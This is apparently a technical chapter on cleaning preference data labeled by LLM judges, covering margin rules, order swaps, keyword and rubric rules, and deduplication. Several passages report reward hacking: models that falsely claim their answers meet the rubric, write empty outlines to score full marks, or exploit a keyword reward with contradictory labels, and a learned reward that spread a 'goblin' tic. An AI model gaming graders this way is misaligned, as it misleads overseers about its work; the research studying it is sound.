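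When a judge compares two outputs without scoring them, developers can ask for the verdict twice, swapping the order the second time. In *PersonalPlan*, Wen, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to plan programming lessons and had three LLM judges compare the resulting lessons with those from other systems. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and if its two verdicts disagreed, the result counted as a tie. They used this rule only for evaluation, since their training reward contains no LLM judge. In preference training, developers would usually have to drop tied pairs, because DPO needs a winner and a loser.

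Counting reversals as ties makes ties harder to interpret. The larger version of the PersonalPlan model tied with Qwen3-Max in 52% of comparisons, but a tie in that count may mean only that a judge contradicted itself. Unsound verdicts can also pass the swapped-order check. It always catches a judge that picks the first answer every time, but a judge that guesses at random names the same winner in both orders half the time.

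Zarei and colleagues instead changed the question, letting the judge answer "Equal" and having it compare the summaries criterion by criterion before giving a verdict. Together, these changes cut disagreement between orders by 44% to 65% in all eight combinations of judge and layout. They also counted it as disagreement when the judge answered "Equal" in only one of the two orders, so the improvement doesn't come from simply relabelling reversals as ties.

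An older rule keeps every pair but limits the judge's confidence. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic researchers had a language model choose between two answers according to written principles, and used its probabilities as targets for training a reward model. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, they clamped its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Without the clamp, the policy learned to give more extreme responses. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% target corresponds to a reward margin of only about 0.4, compared with about 4.6 for a 99% target.

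A margin threshold keeps the pairs on which the judge is confident, whereas clamping is meant to correct for overconfidence. A clamp weakens a wrong verdict without reversing it, and it also removes the difference between a 65% verdict and a 99% one.

### Effects on training

Lin and colleagues trained reward models on the pairs with the largest margins, keeping between 40% and 100% of the data, and then used those reward models to train three language models. GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with the preferred answers in the data set. For Llama-2-7B, the win rate rose from 80% with all the data to 90% with the top 60%. For Mistral-7B, it rose from 64% to 75% with the top half. These are the best results from several cut-offs, and randomly chosen subsets of the data did worse at nearly every size. Stricter cuts generally lowered performance, which the researchers attribute to the reward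 model learning too simple a preference.

On held-out pairs, however, the reward models trained on filtered pairs were about as accurate as those trained on random subsets. The filter had made them more confident, raising the average probability they gave to the preferred answer.

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) make a broader comparison with PrefCleanBench, a benchmark of 13 ways of cleaning preference data. Some use an LLM judge, some use reward models, and others use simple measures such as prompt complexity. Yeh and Li applied each method to four public data sets, trained Llama3-8B on the cleaned data with DPO and scored its answers with a reward model that had not been used in the cleaning. The table shows the average scores for some of the methods. A pair is "disputed" if the judge prefers the answer that the data set marks as rejected.

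| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove pairs with the smallest margins | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Remove pairs disputed by one LLM judge | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Remove pairs disputed by most of six reward models | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip the labels of those same pairs | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
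| Keep only the most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

The margin rule helped a little on three data sets and hurt on the fourth. It subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and removes the pairs with the smallest margins. It therefore removes pairs in which the rejected answer scored higher before it reaches close calls. Yeh and Li tried removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the pairs and reported the best result for each data set, which makes the rule look better than it would with a cut-off chosen in advance. On UltraFeedback, the score fell steadily as they removed more pairs.

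They also report how often each cleaned model won or tied against the original, with GPT-4o as judge. The margin rule looks better by that measure, at 68% even on UltraFeedback. But the measure counts ties as successes, so a model no better than the original could also score above 50%.

Majority voting by six reward models had the best average score on all four data sets. Removing a pair only when all six disputed its label worked much worse, scoring below uncleaned data on three of the four. Yeh and Li examined examples and found that the committee and the single LLM judge mostly disagreed about answers of similar quality. If both answers are harmful, for instance, a single judge still has to pick one, and roughly half the time its pick matches the label and the pair stays. A split committee is more likely to remove the pair.

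Removing disputed pairs generally worked better than flipping their labels, partly because swapped labels weren't the problem in many of them. In HelpSteer2, many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Neither answer to such a prompt is worth learning from, whichever is labeled "chosen".

Majority voting also helped with most other training algorithms and base models, but on HelpSteer2 with an algorithm called CPO, the score dropped from 6.92 to 4.31. Yeh and Li point out that they had no true labels, so they could not measure how many bad pairs each method caught or how many good ones it removed. Their results also depend mainly on learned judges, which may share biases with the committee. Human judgments agreed well with GPT-4o's, but this check covered only 50 examples from one data set.

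Close pairs can also be worth keeping. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) describes the opposite rule, selecting pairs with small gaps because they are hard. On one data set, reward models trained on the tenth of pairs selected this way did better than those trained on a random tenth. This doesn't necessarily contradict Lin and colleagues, because the best rule probably depends on how accurate the labels already are. A close pair can teach a model a fine distinction if it is labeled correctly, but a wrong label teaches the model a mistake.

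### When the judge is confidently wrong

Margin rules assume that mistakes have small margins. This assumption holds for random errors, but a systematic bias can produce wrong labels with large margins.

Suppose a judge labels 100 pairs, each with one long and one short answer. The longer answer is truly better by 1 point in 50 pairs and truly worse by 1 point in the other 50, so length does not predict quality. The judge measures quality perfectly but adds 1.5 points to the longer answer's score. The longer answer then wins every pair, by 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 points when it is better and by −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 points when it is worse, so half of the labels are wrong.

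A threshold of 1 removes all 50 wrong labels and none of the correct ones, which makes it a perfect filter by the usual standard. The 50 removed pairs included every pair in which the shorter answer was better, so the longer answer wins in all the pairs that remain. A model trained on those pairs can get every label right just by counting words.

If the judge adds 3 points for length, the margins become 4 and 2, and the same threshold removes nothing. The Bradley-Terry formula gives each of the 50 wrong labels an 88% probability of being correct.

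When the judge's bias is small, the threshold itself can skew the data toward longer answers. If the judge adds only 0.5 points to the longer answer, that answer wins by 1.5 when it is better and loses by 0.5 when it is worse. Every label is correct, and each length wins half the time. But the threshold then removes every pair that the shorter answer won, so the longer answer wins all the remaining pairs.

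| Points added for length | Wrong labels before filtering | Pairs kept at a threshold of 1 | Wrong labels kept | Kept pairs won by the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 |

If the bias b is greater than 1, the margins are b + 1 and b − 1, and only a threshold between them separates correct labels from wrong ones. Choosing that threshold requires knowing b, and a team that knows b can subtract it instead. That makes every label correct and every margin equal to 1, so the team doesn't need to discard any pairs.

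Real pairs vary far more than this, so the effect will usually be partial, but the concern is practical. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) describes a method that selects pairs by reward gap. Its developers expected the uncorrected gaps to be unreliable, so they first corrected for length by balancing the training sample and adding a length term to the reward model's loss. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection*, however, adjusting the gaps for length brought no improvement, and selecting the longest pairs worked clearly worse than selecting by gap, so the gaps in that experiment evidently reflected much more than length.

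### What a swap or a second judge adds

A margin rule uses only the judge's own scores, so it can't catch an error the judge makes confidently. Judging the pair again with the answers swapped can catch some of these errors. Suppose answer A is worse than answer B by 0.5, and the judge adds 2 points to whichever answer comes first. With A first, A wins by 1.5 and passes a threshold of 1. With B first, B wins by 2.5. The change of winner shows that the judge made an error, and averaging the two results cancels the position bonus, leaving B ahead by the true 0.5. DeepSeek's averaging over random orders for its reward-model data works on the same principle.

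Checking both orders doubles the number of judgments, even though many pairs get the same verdict either way. Similarity between the answers is a poor guide to which pairs need the check, since Zarei and colleagues found that answers were only negligibly more alike in pairs whose verdict reversed than in stable pairs. The judge's internal activations are a more promising guide. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could predict reversals from the activations in one order, for all four judges tested.

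Swapping reveals only biases tied to position. A judge that favours length will favour the longer answer in either position, and the same is true of tone. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. Most of the irrelevant cues they tested mainly flipped verdicts that the models had been unsure of beforehand. This is weaker support for margin rules than it seems, because the researchers could see the judge's probability without the cue, while a developer filtering real data sees it only after the cue has had its effect. Good calibration, meaning probabilities that match how often the judge is right, did not protect against these biases.

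A second judge can catch a length bias that it doesn't share. In the example with 3 extra points for length, an unbiased second judge would dispute exactly the 50 wrong labels that the margin rule missed. Removing those pairs leaves 50 correct labels, but the longer answer wins in all of them, so the data is as skewed toward length as before. Flipping the disputed labels instead gives 100 correct labels, with the longer answer winning half the time.

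Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, filtered millions of existing preference pairs with two judges. They kept a pair only if its original label agreed with a reward model trained on human-verified labels and with a second judge, which was either a group of LLM judges or their best current reward model. They then tried flipping discarded pairs and adding them back. Their 8-billion-parameter reward model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Flipping usually did worse than removal in PrefCleanBench, and the results probably differ because the Skywork pipeline had human-verified labels to guide it. In a smaller experiment, filtering with LLMs alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3.

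Adding judges helps less if they resemble one another. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, shared a base model or had very similar training data. Yeh and Li drew their six-model committee from the same leaderboard, so its votes may be less independent than they look.

A small set of human-labelled pairs allows a more direct test. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* measures a reward model's accuracy separately on pairs where people preferred the longer answer and pairs where they preferred the shorter one. A judge that adds 1.5 points for length, as in the example above, would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second.

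## Keyword, phrase and formatting rules

Keyword, phrase and formatting rules start from a specific complaint, unlike margin thresholds and order swaps. The judge gives extra credit for a pet word, a compliment to the user, a bulleted list or a claim that the answer is correct, and someone writes a rule against that feature. Such a rule is easy to write and read, but it depends only on wording, and the same word can be an annoying habit in one answer and necessary in another.

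### How presentation changes verdicts

Researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University measured the problem in *Auditing the Judge*, a 2026 preprint. They automatically searched cases where LLM judges disagreed with people for features that could explain the disagreement. To measure how strongly each feature affected verdicts, they took cases where the judge and people agreed, changed the presentation and checked whether the verdict changed. A reversal in these cases is probably a mistake, because the original verdict matched human judgment.

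Rewriting answers as comprehensive lists reversed 28.6% of verdicts on average, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026). A focus on implementation reversed 19.6%, a professional tone 15.4%, technical jargon 8.3% and a narrative structure 7.9%. Lists reversed 39.4% of the verdicts of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, about as many as changes in answer length did in a separate test (36.6%). The two effects may overlap, since a comprehensive list can easily be longer than the paragraph it replaces.

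The researchers also used regression to estimate and remove each feature's effect on the judge's decisions, much as AlpacaEval does for length. EconoTimes reports that this corrected about 31.8% of the shifts caused by bias.

Adding a second judge may not help much either, because judges often share this bias. The five judges Soumik tested differed on length, but all had a strong style bias, with scores between 0.76 and 0.92, compared with 0.04 or less for position bias.

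Some features, such as citations, look like evidence of quality. In *Justice or Prejudice* (2024), LLM judges favoured answers with citations even when the citations were fake. A phrase rule can't fix this, because a fake citation has the same form as a real one, so a person or program has to look up the source.

Rules also cover only the features that people have noticed, and noticing a bias can take months, even when it involves a word as conspicuous as "goblin". *BiasScope* (2026) describes a system in which language models search for judges' biases without starting from a list of known ones. Its developers used it to build a harder version of JudgeBench, a test for LLM judges, and four of the five strong models they tried did no better on it than random guessing.

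### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's staff began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include those words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time, and a single "little goblin" in an answer could be charming.

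Mentions of the creatures became much more common after GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated in responses that used "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions asked for a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

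The concentration alone doesn't prove that training was at fault, since a prompt that asks for playfulness will draw out some odd metaphors anyway. The stronger evidence comes from the rewards. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In effect, this measures a word's uplift:

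uplift = mean reward of outputs with the word − mean reward of outputs without it.

The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored responses with the creature words higher than those without them in 76.2% of the data sets. If the words had no effect on the score, the figure should have been around half. OpenAI doesn't describe how this reward worked, but it was probably a learned judge, because a program with fixed rules can hardly grade playfulness.

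The 76.2% is a share of data sets, so it doesn't show how many points a goblin added. The comparison also doesn't control for other differences between outputs. Those with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the judge may have been rewarding the playfulness. Rewriting the same answer with and without the goblin, as in *Auditing the Judge*, would separate the two effects. The distinction matters little for training, though, because the policy learns to produce goblins if they reliably appear in the answers that score well.

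The judge also may not have made a mistake on any single answer. The designers had asked for playfulness, and a goblin metaphor is playful. The problem was the repetition across millions of answers, as with the apologies that Meta's team balanced in the Llama 3 data.

The Nerdy reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but the habit spread. OpenAI found that goblin mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without that prompt, though from a much lower starting point. Reusing the model's own outputs can reinforce this. Reinforcement learning makes the word more common, some of the resulting answers become fine-tuning examples, and the next model learns the word by imitation before any judge has scored its answers. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", and further work also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

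*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) deliberately recreated the habit to study how trained traits generalise. The researchers gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, 10,000 ordinary prompts with instructions to be nerdy and always include a goblin. They then used a keyword filter in reverse, keeping only the answers that contained the word "goblin". In one example, a user asks what time it is in Perth and the model offers ancient goblin wisdom.

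### Removing the reward, the examples or the words

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4's answers dropped. This changed what users saw but did not remove the trained habit. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 had.

OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins. This corrects the source of the habit without a list of words, so it can't delete a goblin that belongs in a fantasy story. But it doesn't affect examples that earlier models have already written, and it came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause.

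OpenAI also filtered out training data that contained creature words. This breaks the loop that passes one model's habit to the next. Reinforcement learning could have brought the goblins back if the reward had stayed in place, as could fine-tuning on the remaining examples if they had not been removed. OpenAI published no separate results for the two changes, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

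For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used the remaining option and added an instruction to the Codex prompt against talking about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query." The ban appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*.

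An instruction like this is not a filter, because no code enforces it and it plays no part in choosing or scoring training examples. Its advantage over a word list is that the model can interpret "other creatures" and "relevant", so the ban extends to animals that nobody listed and makes an exception for a question about pigeons. But the model still tends to mention goblins once the instruction is removed. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the ban, for users who want the model to mention creatures again. The command is itself a keyword filter, which deletes every line of the instructions that contains "goblins".

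### What a word list gets wrong

When OpenAI searched the GPT-5.5 data for other creatures, it found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. People ask about frogs in biology lessons, fairy tales and pet care, but few people ask a coding assistant about ogres. A word belongs on a filter's list only if most of its uses come from the habit developers want to remove.

Suppose "goblin" and "frog" each appear in 1,000 of 100,000 training examples. "Goblin" is a tic in 900 of its examples, but "frog" is a tic in only 100. A list with only "goblin" removes 900 tics and 100 good examples. Adding "frog" removes another 100 tics but also 900 good examples. Both words have a hit rate of 1%, so the hit rate doesn't show which entry is useful and which is harmful. Someone has to read a sample of the matches to find out.

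Misses are harder to measure, because developers can't find them by reading the matches. A list made in response to the first complaints would have included "goblin" and "gremlin" but not "raccoon". It would also miss the word for goblin in another language, or a description such as "mischievous little creature". Developers can find candidates more systematically by running the uplift calculation on every common word instead of waiting for complaints. Most words with a positive uplift will be harmless, though, and should not be banned. For example, correct proofs may well contain "therefore" more often than incorrect ones.

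Keyword matching itself can go wrong. The simplest method looks for a string of letters anywhere in the text, so it finds "ogre" in "progress" and "troll" in "controlled". Matching only whole words fixes both errors, but then "goblin" no longer matches "goblins", and "pigeon" still matches a sentence about a real pigeon.

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes an error of this type in code that read an LLM judge's verdicts. The judge graded a small model's answers to trivia questions as CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR, and the code first checked whether the verdict contained "CORRECT". Because "INCORRECT" contains that string too, the code counted every INCORRECT verdict as correct. Out of 200 verdicts, it reported 190 correct, 10 retracted and none incorrect.

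The researchers noticed the error because a model with 1.5 billion parameters could not plausibly have started with 100% accuracy, and because they had read some of its wrong answers. They fixed the code by matching whole words and testing for "INCORRECT" first. The judge had not caused the error. If the error had affected fewer verdicts, say 5%, the totals would have looked normal and the researchers might have blamed the judge.

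Instead of deleting every example that matches, developers can balance a word's frequency, as the Llama 3 team did with apologies. For a word like "frog", balancing would discard fewer examples than deletion, but most of those discarded would still be good.

### Bans written into the rubric

Flattery is hard to catch with a word list. "Great question" is easy to match, but a model can compliment a user in many other ways, and matching "great" alone would also catch sentences that aren't flattery. An LLM judge can recognise compliments it has never seen before, so some developers ban flattery in the judge's rubric instead.

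When Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its 2025 model Kimi K2, the model judged its own answers to creative writing and other tasks without a checkable answer. It compared pairs of answers against several sets of criteria. One set, meant to prevent reward hacking, had two rules. An answer must not begin with a compliment to the user or the question, and it must not contain any sentence or clause explaining why it is good or how it fulfilled the request. The second rule is aimed at self-praise that could sway the judge.

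These rules are weaker than a filter in code because the judge itself applies them. Moonshot could make some criteria mandatory, but the judge could weigh the rest against its own preferences. If the judge tends to favor compliments, that tendency works against the rule penalizing them.

Moonshot's researchers acknowledge that, as a side effect, the rubric may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous or subjective. They give two reasons. The first is that one general criterion calls for a single, well-defined answer whenever the user wants a choice. The second is that the rules against reward hacking, as they describe them, prohibit self-praise, disclaimers and hedging such as "this may not be accurate".

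Neither rule mentions hedging, but a judge that has learned to penalise "this answer is thorough" can easily penalise "this may not be accurate" too, because both comment on the quality of the answer. Readers lose no information when self-praise is removed, but a warning of doubt may be the most important sentence in a piece of medical advice. The researchers don't measure how often the model overstated its certainty, so the size of this problem is unknown.

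Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, describe a narrower rule from the Chinese company Ant Group. They found many recurring patterns in answers with suspiciously high rewards and wrote a rule against two of them: opening praise for the user's question and favourable comments on the answer itself. An answer with either one scores zero. The rule doesn't penalise statements of doubt, because it covers only favourable comments.

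They call the rule deterministic, although it is a prompt that has a language model make the decision in steps. To find opening praise, the model isolates the first sentence and checks whether it is about the user's question and whether it praises that question. The sample keywords for praise include "good", "great" and "interesting". "This is a great question" meets both conditions, but "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" doesn't, because it praises the field. A plain keyword search for "interesting" would have flagged that sentence too. The first condition excludes such false matches, as reading the matches did for "frog".

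The rule, though precisely worded, can still miss praise and raise false alarms. It ends the first sentence at the first full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or line break. In an answer that begins "Hello! What a great question," the first sentence is therefore "Hello!", and the compliment goes unpenalized. A strict reading would also give zero to an entire answer that begins "It's good that you asked, because these two medicines can interact dangerously," because that sentence praises the question.

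Huang and colleagues report that the rule prevented sudden jumps in reward and let them train for longer. They don't give figures for training with and without it, or say how many good answers it rejected.

### Using phrases to choose answers for regrading

Keyword rules do less damage if a match only prompts closer inspection. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a keyword rule this way in *OPD Before RL* to study models that had learned to tell the judge their answers were correct.

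They trained small models on science questions, with the open model Qwen3-32B checking each answer against a rubric. In one version, the small model first imitated answers from a larger model that could see the rubric, then went through reinforcement learning. In the other, it first wrote its own answers and learned from the larger model's probabilities for each next token, then went through the same reinforcement learning.

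The version that began with imitation learned to claim success. One task asked for the derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, a formula in physics for how likely a system is to be in each state. The model wrote that the derivation was present, that the text was at least 7,000 words long and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." Its answer contained no derivation, and the judge gave it full marks. An answer from the other version contained actual formulas and scored 0.648. The larger model's default instructions at the start of the process had told it not to mention the rubric, but such claims still emerged later.

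To find out how much of the score came from these claims, Wang and colleagues searched 4,096 answers from step 600 for phrases about the rubric or the answer's own correctness. The search flagged 3,082 of them, or 75.2%, compared with 1.7% for the other version. They then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, telling it not to give credit for claims alone and to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met. A final check removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading or merely asked for an answer.

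| Grading of the 4,096 answers | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.830 |
| After the judge regraded flagged answers | 0.422 |
| After the check on quotations | 0.404 |

Since the unflagged answers kept their scores, the flagged ones must have lost about 0.57 points on average. Nearly all of the drop came from asking the same judge a better question. Qwen3-32B could evidently detect a missing derivation but had not been checking for one. This suggests that some of a judge's apparent limits are faults in its prompt.

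The original scores had also become less useful for training. In 41.2% of the groups, all eight answers to a question received full marks, so with group-relative training the policy could learn nothing from the rubric on those questions.

In this arrangement, a false alarm leads to one extra call to the judge, and a good answer can regain its marks. The list can thus include broad phrases that would be too risky in a ban. Misses are still a problem, because an answer that avoids the listed phrases keeps its original score. If the new grades are right, the true average could therefore be even lower than 0.404.

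The new grades might also be too harsh. In the other version, the average fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but so few honest answers went through the stricter prompt that this is little evidence of how it affects them. For their final comparison of training methods, Wang and colleagues dropped the keyword search and had a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, apply the stricter grading to every answer. They could afford to because each test set had only 500 questions, whereas the search saves money when there are too many answers to regrade.

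A phrase search written to catch one trick can miss another. When the researchers changed the larger model's instructions to ask for a complete answer, without telling it to maximise the score, the small model learned to write outlines. Its answer on why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation included instructions to "Provide a quantitative example" and to discuss performance, but did neither, and scored 30 out of 30. The researchers wrote a new rule that flagged any answer with at least five bullet points beginning with instructions like "Discuss" or "Provide".

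By step 896, the outline rule flagged 42.6% of answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The rule also matches good advice, such as recipes and checklists, whose bullet points begin with instructions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat a match as a reason to regrade, not as proof of a problem.

They used both searches only to analyse finished answers, so the results don't show what a model would learn if the regraded scores were its reward.

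### When a keyword rule is the reward

Keyword rules are even easier to exploit than learned judges when the policy's reward comes directly from them. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* while training a model to screen requests to a chatbot. The model labels each request harmful or harmless and writes a short explanation, which the system passes to the chatbot as advice.

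A keyword-matching reward gave credit to answers that contradicted themselves. In one example, a user wanted to find places that didn't check customers' ages before serving alcohol. The model's output began with the standard sentence labeling the request harmless, then explained that the request could enable underage drinking and that promoting such places would be harmful. The output still earned credit because the reward matched the "harmless" sentence without comparing it with the explanation.

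The researchers replaced the keyword reward with an LLM judge, which rejected the same output. Over the first six steps of training, the keyword reward rose sharply to nearly 1.0, while the judge scored more strictly. Six steps is a very short run. A reward near 1.0 could also mean that the model had mastered the task, but the contradictory example makes exploitation the more likely explanation.

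The judge that detected the contradiction follows strict rules written in its prompt. Each text must contain exactly one of two permitted labels, word for word, and the model's label must match the correct one. The judge then checks whether the explanation fits the label and roughly agrees with a reference explanation. The reward is 1 if everything passes and 0 otherwise.

Ordinary code could check the labels more consistently than a language model and with less compute. Only comparing the label with the explanation requires understanding the text. The keyword reward failed because it was also used for that comparison.

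## Removing duplicates and near-duplicates

A judge that scores answers one at a time can't detect repetition across them, whether of whole answers or of habits such as apologizing or mentioning goblins. It therefore scores the thousandth copy of an answer as high as the first, and if it overrates that kind of answer, all thousand copies end up in the selected data.

Selecting by score can also make repetition much more common than it was among the candidates. Suppose a model writes 10,000 answers, 500 of them near-copies of one another, and a team keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. If all 500 near-copies are kept, they go from 5% of the candidates to 50% of the training data, even though each one's score may be correct on its own.

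*Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder form of this problem. The researchers had Llama-3.3-70B rate examples from two open post-training data sets and kept about 80,000 with top ratings. Requests for information fell from 25% and 20% of the two sources to 12% of the selection. A Llama model trained on the selection did worse on a coding test than one trained on a sample of either source. Adding 3,000 slightly lower-rated examples from neglected categories raised the coding score from 48.8 to 51.2. The judge had again rated each example without regard to the rest of the set, though here the selected examples weren't copies.

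The effect can be strong enough to make selecting data by a learned score worse than selecting it at random. *Data-DPO*, a 2026 study of training data for models that handle images and text, selected a tenth of the data by a learned preference score alone. The resulting model scored 92.33 on a combined measure, against 95.30 for a model trained on a random tenth. Adding a term for how much each example differed from those already selected raised the model's result to 99.26.

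### Exact matches, shared words and similar meanings

The simplest method deletes exact matches after normalising the text. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a benchmark for reward models, puts every prompt in lower case and removes everything except letters and digits. This catches copies that differ only in capitals, spacing or punctuation. Taken literally, the rule also merges "Solve x + 2 = 5" with "Solve x − 2 = 5", because it removes the plus and minus signs.

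Removing duplicate preference pairs also requires choosing which text to compare. *CuratorKIT* compares the prompt and both answers together, so it keeps two pairs with the same prompt and chosen answer if their rejected answers differ. An answer that the judge overrates can therefore appear in the data several times as the chosen answer.

Exact matching misses a copy with one changed word, so other methods measure overlap. Self-Instruct, a 2022 method for having a language model write new training instructions, used a measure called ROUGE-L. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and computes

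ROUGE-L = 2 × (length of shared sequence) / (words in text A + words in text B).

Self-Instruct added a new instruction only if its word-overlap score against every existing one was below 0.7. "Write a short poem about the sea" and "Write a short poem about the moon" share six of their seven words, so they score 12/14, or 0.86, and the filter rejects the second. "Compose some verses on the ocean" shares only "the" with the first and scores 0.15, so the filter keeps it even though it asks for nearly the same thing.

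Comparing every pair of texts takes a lot of computation, since 100,000 examples form about 5 billion pairs. A common shortcut is MinHash, which splits each text into short overlapping runs of words or characters and gives every run a pseudo-random number. The chance that two texts have the same lowest number equals the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across the two texts. Repeating this with many numberings gives each text a short list of lowest numbers, and the fraction of positions where two lists match is a good estimate of that ratio. *NaturalReasoning* (2025) removes questions with a word-level similarity above 0.55, while an example configuration for CuratorKIT sets the threshold at 0.85 for three-character sequences. Because the thresholds apply to different units, the higher one isn't necessarily more lenient.

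To compare meanings, developers use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get lists that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures this similarity, with 1 meaning the same direction. Zhou and Li group prompts with a cosine similarity of at least 0.70 and keep one per group. They started with 5,551 prompts, and pattern rules for role-play instructions and non-English text removed 1,276. Exact matching then removed 712 and the embedding step another 192, leaving 3,371. These were prompts for a test, and no judge had scored them, so the figures illustrate the method but not its effect on a judge's selections.

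Embeddings handle shared templates better than word overlap does. *Fine-T2I* (2026), a data set of prompts for image generators, uses them because its machine-written prompts often share a sentence structure but differ in important details. Similarity can also serve as a first pass. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) looks for pairs of questions with a similarity above 0.8, then asks a language model whether both ask for the same fact. A question about a person's birthplace and one about the same person's profession can exceed that threshold and still count as different.

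### Llama 3's selection step

The Llama 3 team removed near-duplicates after its judges had scored the data, and used the scores to decide which copy to keep. It first clustered complete dialogues with RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. Within each cluster, it sorted the dialogues by quality score multiplied by difficulty score. It then went down the list, keeping a dialogue only if its highest cosine similarity to the earlier ones was below a threshold. This procedure is called greedy because it never revisits a decision.

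Here is an invented cluster of five dialogues with a threshold of 0.8. (Meta didn't publish its threshold.)

| Dialogue | Quality | Difficulty | Product | Most similar dialogue already kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 | none | keep |
| B | 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 | A, 0.91 | drop |
| C | 0.7 | 3 | 2.1 | A, 0.55 | keep |
| D | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | A, 0.72 | keep |
| E | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | C, 0.88 | drop |

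The filter removes E, even though it has the highest quality score in the cluster, because it is easy and resembles C. Whether the filter also removes D depends on a detail that Meta's description leaves open. Suppose D has a similarity of 0.84 to B, which was already removed. If the filter compares each dialogue only with those already kept, as in the table, D stays. But Meta's wording refers to the examples "seen so far", which could include B, and then the filter would remove D too.

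A small change in the judge's score can alter more than one result. If A's quality score were 0.75, its product would be 2.25 and B would come first. The filter would then keep B and remove both A and D. Only B and C would remain, because C's similarity to B is 0.60.

A rule that keeps only the highest-scoring answer from each group of near-duplicates limits repetition, but it lets the judge choose which answer stays. Suppose there are 100 groups of ten near-identical answers. In each group, two answers open with a compliment to the user, and the judge scores those two highest. Before duplicate removal, 20% of the answers open with a compliment. Afterwards, all 100 remaining answers do. Keeping a random answer from each group would have left the share at about 20%. Duplicate removal can therefore strengthen a judge's bias while making the data look more varied.

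*OmniEdu* (2026), a family of models for education, reverses the order of these steps for its most overrepresented sources. It first uses embeddings to pick a varied subset, cutting one source from 60,180 examples to 5,000, and then has GPT-5.6-Terra score what is left. The judge therefore has no influence on which near-duplicate is kept, and if it rejects that one, a better version of the same example may already be gone.

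### What similarity rules miss

Two answers can share a habit without being similar overall. An explanation of tax law and a recipe that both mention goblins are far apart by any of these measures, and so are stories with different characters but the same theme. A low similarity threshold might catch some of these, but it would also remove many answers that merely share a subject. *Benchmark Shadows* (2026) describes the same problem in data for models that handle images and text, where examples can look varied individually but repeat the same instructions throughout.

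The embedding model is also learned and makes its own errors. It may place "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" very close together because the sentences are otherwise almost identical. The judge's score then decides which dose stays in the data. Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* that leading encoders built on language models produce highly redundant embeddings, which makes examples harder to tell apart. After they compressed the embeddings to reduce this redundancy, a model trained on a selected 3.5% of the data scored 0.71 points higher on average than one trained on the full set.

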